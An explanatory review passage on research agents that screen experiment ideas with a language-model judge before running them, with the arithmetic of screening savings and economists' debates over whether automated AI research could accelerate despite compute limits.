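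Small trends are therefore hard to detect, but large ones should be visible. If an idea's gain grows by 5 per cent with each tenfold increase in training compute, C, and the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), the idea lowers the loss by an extra 0.24 per cent with each increase. Three of the four prediction errors in the *ArchSpace* test were larger than that. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase, which would lower the loss by more than 4 per cent. Trends over several sizes could identify the scale-dependent ideas that matter most, provided the benefit already grows at sizes a laboratory can afford to test.

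## How much do research agents gain by choosing before they run?

In their developers' own tests, research agents that rank several ideas before running one have done better than agents that run the first idea they propose. With 100 training runs each, one such system improved a small language model's score by 10.7 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for a plain agent loop. Another took about 15 hours to reach a score that took an unguided agent 24 hours. Most of the tests were small, and the predictions used to rank ideas usually improved by much more than the final results did.

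### Where the judge enters the loop

A plain autoresearch loop runs every change it proposes. A pre-run judge adds a choice before the run:

1. The agent proposes several changes to the current program.
2. The judge ranks them using their descriptions or code.
3. The loop runs only the top one or the top few.
4. The loop records what it tried and whether it worked, so that the judge can use the record next time.

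*Rehearse* describes a system of the same name, built at the Chinese company Tencent, that proposes five changes and runs one. A language model compares all ten possible pairs in both orders, which takes 20 comparisons per training run. An idea gets a vote only if the model picks it both times. Foster and colleagues generate 15 candidates and choose among them with a knockout tournament.

Judging candidates costs little compared with training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that scoring 16 candidates with Claude Opus 5 costs about $6.30, or about 5 per cent of the cost of a typical experiment in their collection, which takes 42 hours on an H100 processor.

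The possible benefit is much larger. If one of five ideas works, a random pick finds it 20 per cent of the time. In a simulation in *Rehearse*, the judge finds it 54 per cent of the time without a record of earlier attempts and 61 per cent with one. The simulation optimistically assumes that errors in different comparisons are independent, but a judge that overrates an idea will probably do so in every comparison.

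### Learning from past experiments

Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 experiment records from nine research environments. Each environment has its own starting program, data, compute budget and measure of success. Six are for pretraining small language models, two for training existing models further, and one for speeding up a finished model. Together the experiments took 171,862 H100 hours.

They use the term "research world model" for a judge that predicts the results of experiments in many such environments. They put past records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5 and asked it to predict the gain from a new change, rather than training such a judge. Records from the same environment raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains from 0.506 to 0.774. The table also includes a simple statistical method that predicts each gain from the most similar past changes.

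| Environment | Past records | Opus 5 without records | Similar past changes | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining (diffusion model) | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Training for mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Training for programming | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speed of a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

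On OLMo3-100M, the records mattered more than the choice of judge. Of 13 language models, the worst with records (0.64) beat the best without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89.

Records from other environments helped less. Opus 5 received 244 records from four pretraining environments and predicted the results of 71 changes in a fifth. Over five such tests, the average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729, but in two of them the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

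Experience from one setup can also mislead in another. One change tested in the Nanochat environment was a variant of the Muon optimizer, which Nanochat already used. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so the statistical method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. The change made the score worse by 0.036, close to the 0.035 loss that Opus 5 predicted without any records. Adding Muon to a program that lacks it is a different experiment from altering a program that already has it, even if the descriptions look alike. Over all the Nanochat changes, the statistical method's correlation was −0.17, whereas the records raised Opus 5's from 0.57 to 0.71.

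### Choosing 3 changes from 16

To measure how often a judge misses the best idea, and at what cost, Wang and colleagues formed pools of 16 changes they had already tested, let each method choose three, and calculated the regret:

regret = best gain among the 16 − best gain among the 3 chosen

If the best change in the pool improves the score by 0.030 and the best of the chosen three improves it by 0.025, the regret is 0.005. Records from the same environment reduced Opus 5's regret by 58.2 per cent on average. Records from other environments reduced it by 52.2 per cent, although regret rose slightly on Marin, one of the five targets.

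These percentages make the benefit of the records look larger than it is, because the judge already chose well without them. In the tests with records from other environments, random choice had an average regret of 0.0111 bits per byte, Opus 5 without records 0.0025, and Opus 5 with records 0.0012. The records reduced average regret by 0.0013, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 in scores from retraining an unchanged starting program with new seeds.

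They also simulated a longer search on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and the judge chose three, for a total of 24 experiments. The judge saw the results of its earlier choices and could return to changes it had passed over. The best gain found was 15.8 per cent larger with 244 records from the same environment, and 11.6 per cent larger with 244 from other environments, than with no records at the start.

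This is encouraging but weak evidence about a working research agent. Wang and colleagues had already measured every candidate, so no agent used the results to think of new ideas. They ran only five simulations, each using 128 changes from the same pool of 231, so the simulations overlapped heavily. Collecting the records also took a lot of compute. At the average compute per experiment for OLMo3-100M, 244 records took about 4,400 H100 hours, ten times as much as the 24 experiments. A laboratory that already has such records should use them, but one that doesn't could instead run many more experiments with the compute needed to collect them.

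### Why judges get worse during a run

Wang's team tested every change against the same starting program. A real loop builds on the changes it has kept, which seems to make prediction harder. The evidence comes from the public logs of AutoSOTA, which starts from a published paper's code and tries to improve its results. *Rehearse* reports that the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6 per cent in the first two rounds to 0.3 per cent from the sixth round on, while the share of changes that helped fell from 70 to 43 per cent.

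Tencent's researchers made 366 pairs of changes from these logs and had three language models judge them without seeing the results. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same program, but one had worked and the other had failed. In the other 70, both had worked, and the models had to pick the one with the larger gain. A judgement counted only if it stayed the same when the two changes were shown in the opposite order.

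Early in a run, the judges gave a consistent answer on 76 per cent of pairs, and 82.8 per cent of those answers were right. Once the program contained three or more successful changes, they gave a consistent answer on 85 per cent of pairs, but only 56.9 per cent of those were right.

A record of past attempts restored most of the lost accuracy, but its form mattered. The best version searches for earlier attempts that resemble the new idea and shows the judge one line for each, stating what changed and whether it worked. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

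| What the judge saw in late decisions | Pairs answered (%) | Answers that were right (%) | Right, share of all pairs (%) | Wrong, share of all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 85 | 56.9 | 48 | 37 |
| The full history | 80 | 70.8 | 57 | 23 |
| The model's own reflections on past attempts | 90 | 74.1 | 67 | 23 |
| A summary of the history | 78 | 80.9 | 63 | 15 |
| Similar attempts only | 77 | 83.5 | 64 | 13 |

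Showing only similar attempts gave the fewest wrong answers, although reflections gave slightly more right ones. Avoiding wrong answers probably matters more here, because a wrong answer can waste a training run, while an inconsistent one just isn't counted as a vote. Showing only similar attempts has a small advantage over a plain summary.

Simply avoiding changes that resemble past failures does not work. A rule that did this was right on only 47.8 per cent of the 23 late pairs it could decide. In one run, lowering the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, but raising it in steps to 0.35 helped. The rule would have counted the failure against the successful change.

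Late decisions may also be harder because chance decides some of the results when the average gain is 0.3 per cent, and nobody can predict those results. But chance cannot explain most of the decline, because a record of similar attempts raised accuracy to 83.5 per cent, and it could not have done so if most of the decline were due to chance.

### Results from complete runs

Tencent's researchers then tested the system in 4,000 training runs on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a forecasting task called ETTh1, and Karpathy's nanochat. They repeated each search of 100 runs with five seeds.

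| Method | nanochat, fall in bits per byte (%) | CIFAR-10, gain in accuracy (%) | ETTh1, fall in error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose one idea and run it | 7.1 | 2.10 | 40.1 |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9 | – | – |
| Propose five and run the judge's choice | 8.4 | – | – |
| The same, with a memory of similar attempts | 10.7 | 2.85 | 54.0 |

The second row is the most useful control. Proposing five ideas and running the first did no better than proposing one, so the gain came from choosing among the ideas. After 30 runs on nanochat, the full system improved the score by 8.9 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for the plain loop. Much of that early lead came from finding a smaller batch size sooner, which is ordinary tuning of the baseline.

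The full system matched the plain loop's final result after 54 runs on CIFAR-10 and 63 on ETTh1. With five seeds, these results are uncertain. A t-test on the published per-seed results gives p-values of about 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for ETTh1.

Foster and colleagues ran a broader test at Meta and the University of Oxford, with 20 machine learning tasks and ten runs per task, each lasting 24 hours on one processor. On their scoring scale, 0 is the worst result by any agent and 1 is the best published result. The unguided agent averaged 0.684. Adding a judge that only read the candidates raised the average to 0.711, and adding one that also ran five-minute pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. These two versions reached the unguided agent's average after 14.9 and 15.5 hours. A randomly chosen run with either judge had about a 59 per cent chance of beating a run without a judge, and the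 confidence intervals only just excluded 50 per cent.

Pilot experiments improved predictions much more than they improved final scores. On a separate set of pairs, three leading models chose the better program 65 to 67 per cent of the time by reading alone. Accuracy was 78.5 per cent with five-minute pilots and 84.0 per cent with four-hour pilots. But pilots use up the agent's time, so the agent with five-minute pilots made slower progress at first, and four-hour pilots would have taken far too long.

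For comparison, Foster and colleagues ran all 15 candidates at every step, kept the one with the best validation score and counted only that candidate's running time. This impractical method still reached only 0.748.

Zheng and colleagues built their judge into a system called ForeAgent, which proposes ten changes, discards low-confidence predictions and runs the top candidate. They compared it with AIDE, the agent it extends, on five scientific prediction contests. ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of the time, explored 3.2 times as many programs and beat about 6 per cent more human contestants on average. Its attempts to improve a program raised the score on hidden test data 53 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for AIDE.

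The gain in final results is the least certain of these findings, because there were only three runs per contest. ForeAgent tied with AIDE on one contest and did slightly worse on another. On a third, which involves telling ships from icebergs in radar images, it beat 53.1 per cent of contestants, compared with 47.5 for AIDE, but the standard deviation between runs was more than 13 points for both. Running the top two candidates instead of one lowered the overall score, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to noisy validation scores.

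### Waste that a judge does not fix

Agents also lose many experiments to avoidable mistakes. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied AIDE on nine tabular-data contests, with ten two-hour runs for each. It found that 46 per cent of the programs AIDE tried hit a bug that AIDE had already met in the same run, because one branch of its search could not see the errors in another.

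A shared list of known bugs and fixes cut this to 7.8 per cent. Of 90 runs, the number with a valid result rose from 73 to 90, and the number that placed in the top tenth of human contestants rose from 22 to 38. This gain required no prediction of which ideas were good.

Failed runs can also make other changes look better than they are. Au and colleagues report that pushing AIDE to tune its hyperparameters raised its score on one contest by 0.388. But the original agent's successful runs already averaged 0.969. Four of its ten runs had failed, and counting them as zero lowers the average to 0.581, a drop equal to the reported gain. The improvement therefore seems to come almost entirely from fewer failures rather than better settings.

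They also tried a better rule for choosing which branch to extend. It favoured branches that had done well but still tried uncertain ones. The number of runs without a result fell from 33 to 15 out of 90, but the best scores hardly changed. One likely reason is that the agent often wrote nearly the same program again, so the judge could gain little by choosing between them.

### From better predictions to better research

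A more accurate judge may not improve results by as much as it improves predictions. The candidates may be too similar, the pilots may use too much compute, or a loop may get another chance to try an idea that the judge first passed over, as in the simulated searches on OLMo3-100M. Wang and colleagues caution that better predictions alone do not guarantee more effective research.

All of these systems optimized a single score that a program could calculate, such as validation loss or a contest result. The nanochat runs lasted 30 minutes each, and the simulated searches used a model with about 100 million parameters. None of these studies tested whether the changes found with a judge's help still worked on much larger models, where some gains shrink and others grow.

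The teams behind the judges also tested their own systems, so the plain loops may be weak baselines. Leaving out the time the judge takes is a smaller problem. *Rehearse* counts only training runs when it compares loops, but when Foster and colleagues included the 40 minutes their reading-only judge took in each 24-hour run, its score fell only from 0.711 to 0.708. A more demanding test would have an independent group tune both loops equally, give them the same total compute, and retrain the final programs at a larger scale with new seeds.

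## Is there a limit to what screening can save?

Research agents that chose among ideas before running them did better than plain loops, but not many times better, partly because the savings from screening are limited. If 3 per cent of ideas work, a perfect pre-run judge would save 97 per cent of full experiments, while a good but imperfect one might save 73 per cent. The saving for a whole laboratory is smaller still, because screening doesn't reduce the compute used for other work. Researchers disagree about whether the savings could compound, with better AI systems choosing better experiments that lead to better AI systems.

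### When ideas either work or fail

Suppose a share p of ideas work and a full experiment always reveals which ones do. A laboratory that tests ideas at random then needs an average of 1/p experiments per success, or about 33 if p is 3 per cent.

Now a judge passes a share s of the good ideas and a share f of the bad ones, and the laboratory runs only the ideas that pass. The number of runs per success becomes

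(ps + (1 − p)f) / (ps)

Dividing 1/p by this gives the factor by which screening cuts the number of runs:

s / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If s is 80 per cent and f is 20 per cent, the judge passes 24 of the 30 good ideas in every 1,000 and 194 of the 970 bad ones. The laboratory then does 218 runs to get 24 successes. That is about 9 runs per success, down from 33 without screening, a reduction by a factor of 3.7.

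This factor has two upper limits. Every success takes at least one run, so the factor cannot exceed 1/p. A useful judge passes good ideas more often than bad ones, so it passes at least a share f of all ideas, and the factor cannot exceed s/f. In the example the limits are 33 and 4, and the factor is already close to 4. Passing every good idea would raise the factor only to 4.5, while halving f to 10 per cent would raise it to 6.6.

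Screening saves the most compute when most ideas fail. If half of all ideas work, 1/p is only 2, and the same judge cuts the runs per success from 2 to 1.25, a factor of 1.6.

It also uses up ideas, because the judge rejects some good ones. The table assumes that 3 per cent of ideas work.

| Share of good and bad ideas passed | Ideas needed per success | Full runs per success | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
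| No screening | 33 | 33 | 1 |
| 80% and 20% | 42 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| 80% and 5% | 42 | 3.0 | 11 |
| 30% and 1.4% | 111 | 2.5 | 13 |

The last row shows the 80-and-20 judge with a higher pass mark, assuming that its scores for good and bad ideas follow normal curves of equal width. A laboratory with plenty of ideas can therefore save more compute by raising the pass mark, even without a better judge.

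A judge that passes 80 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones is better than most judges that researchers have tested. Under the same assumption, given one good idea and one bad one, it would pick the good one 88 per cent of the time. A judge that was right on 77 per cent of such pairs would pass about 70 per cent of good ideas and 30 per cent of bad ones, which gives a saving factor of 2.2. At 60 per cent accuracy, the factor would be only 1.3.

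Screening also takes compute. If judging one idea takes a fraction c of the compute of a full run, the factor becomes s / (ps + (1 − p)f + c). When judging only involves reading a proposal, c is small enough to ignore. But if it requires a proxy run that takes a tenth of the compute of a full one, the factor falls from 3.7 to 2.5.

### When ideas vary in value

Real ideas differ in how much they help, so a laboratory also wants to know how good its chosen idea will be. Suppose the values of ideas are normally distributed, and measure them in standard deviations above the average idea. If the judge's predictions are also normally distributed and have a correlation of r with the outcomes, an idea whose prediction is x standard deviations above average has an expected value of rx.

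The judge's highest prediction among n ideas is on average E_n standard deviations above the mean, where E_n is the expected best of n draws. The idea with that prediction has an expected value of r · E_n, while the best idea has an expected value of E_n. Choosing the judge's top-ranked idea therefore gains, on average, a fraction r of the best idea's advantage over the average one.

The expected best of 16 ideas, E_n, is 1.77. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the ideas' true values would choose an idea worth 0.7 × 1.77, or 1.24, on average. The expected best of five ideas is 1.16 and of six 1.27, so screening 16 ideas and running one is worth about as much as running five or six at random and keeping the best. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to the R² of 0.49 that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved in forecasting Kaggle results, although half the ideas in that test were meant to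 fail.

The next table gives the number of unscreened runs that match a single screened one.

| Ideas screened | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 100 | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 53 | 340 |

For large n, E_n is close to √(2 ln n). If m unscreened runs are worth the same as one screened run, then √(2 ln m) = r√(2 ln n). Squaring both sides gives ln m = r² ln n, so

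m = n^(r²)

When r is 0.7, the exponent is 0.49, so the equivalent number of runs grows roughly as the square root of the number of ideas. The laboratory must screen about four times as many ideas to double it. The formula leaves out a factor that grows slowly with n, so it predicts how the equivalent number of runs grows better than it predicts the number itself. Between 100 and 1,000 ideas, the number in the table grows by a factor of 3.3, and the formula predicts 3.1.

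This model sets no fixed limit on what screening can save. The saving depends on how many different ideas the laboratory can supply, and a language model can write 1,000 proposals that are not all different ideas. If all 16 candidates are versions of one approach, they may succeed or fail together. When the whole batch shares half of the variance in value, the standard deviation within the batch is 71 per cent of what it would be for independent candidates, and the benefit of choosing among them falls with it.

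An idea far better than average may also not be good enough to beat the baseline. If only 3 per cent of ideas work, an idea must be 1.88 standard deviations above the average to match the baseline. The chosen idea averages only 1.24, so it usually fails. It beats the baseline about 21 per cent of the time, which is still seven times as often as a random pick. Even a perfect judge would find a working idea in only 39 per cent of batches, because the other 61 per cent contain none.

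The model probably overstates how well judges select ideas when n is very large. It assumes that r is the same for the highest-scoring ideas as for the rest, but the top idea out of 1,000 may rank first because it best fits a judge's bias, such as a preference for complicated methods. If values have a heavy tail, the benefit of screening also depends heavily on whether the judge recognises the rare large successes, which r alone does not measure.

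### The rest of the budget

Laboratories also use compute for work that screening cannot reduce, such as final training runs and repeated tests of promising results. If a share q of the compute goes to experiments that a judge can screen, and screening divides that part by k, the overall factor is

1 / ((1 − q) + q/k)

If half of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments that can be screened, and screening cuts the compute for those experiments tenfold, the laboratory still uses 55 per cent of its original compute (0.5 + 0.05). It does the same work about 1.8 times as efficiently. Even if screening cut the compute for those experiments to zero, efficiency could only double.

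Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. *AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law* uses it to criticise forecasts that automation will make AI research many times faster. In the essay's discussion, a defender of the forecasts replied that skill at choosing research matters most and carries over fairly well between kinds of work.

The screenable share could be well above half. An Epoch AI estimate quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 in experiments and 10 per cent in final training runs. If a judge could screen all of those experiments, a tenfold saving on them would give a 5.3-fold saving overall, and the 80-and-20 judge's 3.7-fold saving would give a 2.9-fold saving overall. But the estimate counts as an experiment any training that did not directly shape a released model. Nobody outside the company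 knows how much of that training tested new ideas and how much went to tuning or to checking ideas that had already passed.

Those checks can make the relative saving much smaller. Suppose every success needs five more full runs for new seeds, tuning and a test alongside the other recent changes. The total per success is then 38 runs without screening and 14 with it, so screening reduces the number of runs by a factor of 2.7 instead of 3.7.

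The budget formula assumes that the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of successes. Checks do, but a laboratory needs only one final training run however many improvements go into it. If the compute outside the screenable half is fixed in this way, and the laboratory spends everything it saves on more screened experiments, a tenfold saving gives ten times as many successes. This would help only while there were enough good ideas left to find.

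Screening may save more compute than time. A laboratory that can run 33 one-week experiments at once gets its results in a week, and it would still need a week if screening cut the number to 9. The freed processors can test other ideas, but any experiment that builds on the results still has to wait for them. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that such limits on parallel work could delay very rapid progress even after AI systems have automated research.

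### One-off and compounding savings

A fixed saving raises the pace of research once, and the pace then stays at the new level. If training efficiency has been tripling every year and screening makes research 1.8 times faster, efficiency will instead rise by a factor of 3^1.8, or about 7.2, in the first year and in each year after that.

If ideas become harder to find, the second year will be slower. With the 80-and-20 judge, the number of runs per success returns to 33 once the base rate falls from 3 per cent to just under 0.8 per cent. The judge would still save compute compared with random testing, but research would be back at its old pace.

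For savings to compound, each round of progress has to make the next one quicker. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but also produces AI systems that do 1.5 times as much research with the same compute. Each doubling then takes 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times as long as the last, so progress slows down. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 8 and the third about 10.7.

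If the new systems instead get 2.5 times as much research out of the compute, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 6 months, 4.8, 3.8 and so on. The sum of this infinite series is 30 months. No real process could fit infinitely many doublings into 30 months, but progress would accelerate until something else limited it.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats "research taste" as a separate skill that covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, automated coding lets a laboratory set up experiments faster, but this helps less and less as compute for running them becomes scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep helping when compute is fixed. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, taste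 alone can make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives a reason to think taste could improve a long way. Human brains differ very little, yet researchers differ enormously in how well they choose what to work on, which suggests that even the best are far from any natural limit. This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling just above human level, but it doesn't show how fast taste would improve, and the outcome depends on that.

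Screening alone cannot supply that improvement for long. When ideas either work or fail, even a perfect judge needs one run per success, so better judging can't reduce the number of runs any further. When ideas vary in value, going from a judge with r = 0.7 to a perfect one raises the value of the chosen idea by 43 per cent, and judging can't improve beyond that. Screening more ideas helps very slowly, because doubling the advantage of choosing among 16 ideas requires choosing among about 2,900. After that, the AI systems would have to think of better ideas or learn more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project's definition of taste includes both of these abilities, so evidence about judging ideas before they are run addresses only part of what its model covers.

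The group says that only some of the model's numbers come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. There is some evidence that taste is improving. In a comparison by Anthropic, quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers at AI research decisions half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But a win rate does not measure how much more a laboratory would learn from each experiment, so it is not enough to determine whether taste is improving fast enough.

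The length of each round matters too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. In the example above, the twentieth doubling would take less than three days. A better training method improves the next round of research only after someone has used it to train a model, which can take much longer. The AI Futures Project has since changed its model to allow for this delay, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

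### Would a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

People who doubt that AI research could accelerate without more hardware usually argue that researchers need experiments to tell which methods work, that experiments take compute, and that later ideas need more experiments. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who thinks such an acceleration is possible, sets out this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and tries to answer it.

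The precise version uses a formula from economics. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research and K the compute, with both equal to 1 today. The pace of progress is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Researchers at Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, unlimited thinking would make progress less than six times faster. Estimates from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100.

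Much of the dispute therefore depends on a small difference in ρ. The *Takeoff Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario for the near future, assumed that progress would be 25 times faster with an AI system as good as the best human researcher and 250 times faster with a vastly better one. With compute fixed at today's level, the formula allows the 25-fold speedup but not the 250-fold one if ρ is −0.2, and neither if ρ is −0.4. The forecast's model has since been replaced.

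Davidson gives several reasons to expect ρ to be closer to zero in AI research:

- **The estimates cover small changes.** They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply the amount of thinking by thousands.
- **They measure more workers, not better ones.** Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one.
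- **Experiments get cheaper.** If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same compute pays for twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.
- **There are other routes.** A laboratory short of compute can shift to work that needs less of it, such as better software around an existing model.

The third argument matters most for screening, but one objection is that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs may count, and those grow as fast as the models do. An AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of training on human feedback, which may not improve GPT-2 although it works for GPT-3. Davidson answers that algorithms did not improve more slowly over the past decade, even though the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute and the world could therefore run fewer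 of these near-frontier experiments. A commenter pointed out that the number may not have fallen inside a single company, because a laboratory that spends 100 times as much on each model can also spend 100 times as much on experiments.

Another commenter objected to the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and human research effort by three or four at most. If the two were poor substitutes, the slower-growing one should by now be limiting progress and extra compute should be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying more of it. Davidson agreed that this was a strong objection to the simple formula, but thought it weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less. He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that efficiency gains alone could raise effective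 training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

Judges are also limited by experience. A third commenter argued that skill at choosing experiments comes from seeing their results and goes out of date as research moves on. If so, a laboratory that runs fewer experiments would also train its judge more slowly. Davidson replied that AI systems can pool what they learn. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a person may see 10 of them, while every copy of an AI system could learn from all 1,000. Both sides have some support, because records of past experiments helped judges a great deal but helped most in the environment that had produced them.

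Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much thinking. They expected progress to be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. They disagreed about how much better the AI copies could be at choosing experiments. One thought that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another thought that the value of experiments follows a power law and that the AI copies might find more of the very valuable ones. The sample is small and comes from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought says that these views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

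*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, avoids having to choose a value for ρ. It asks how strong the whole feedback loop is today, by multiplying three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. The proportional rise in research output when AI capabilities increase by one point on Epoch AI's index.
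3. The number of index points gained when training efficiency rises by a factor of e, or 2.7. This is about 6.5.

Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the product exceeds 1, so the second number must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points over roughly the same period. Since ln 4 divided by 16 is 0.087, the gain is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the required 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

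That conclusion is sensitive to the first number. If training efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the economists, calls the calibration very loose. It lists several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, including a shortage of compute for experiments, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. An earlier attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute in AI companies was inconclusive.

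The 15 per cent threshold also implies that screening a fixed supply of ideas could contribute little to such an acceleration. If we measure research output by the value of the chosen idea, a judge would have to raise its correlation, r, by 15 per cent for every point on the index. Starting from 0.7, it could do so twice, reaching 0.81 and then 0.93. A third increase would take r above 1, the maximum for a correlation.
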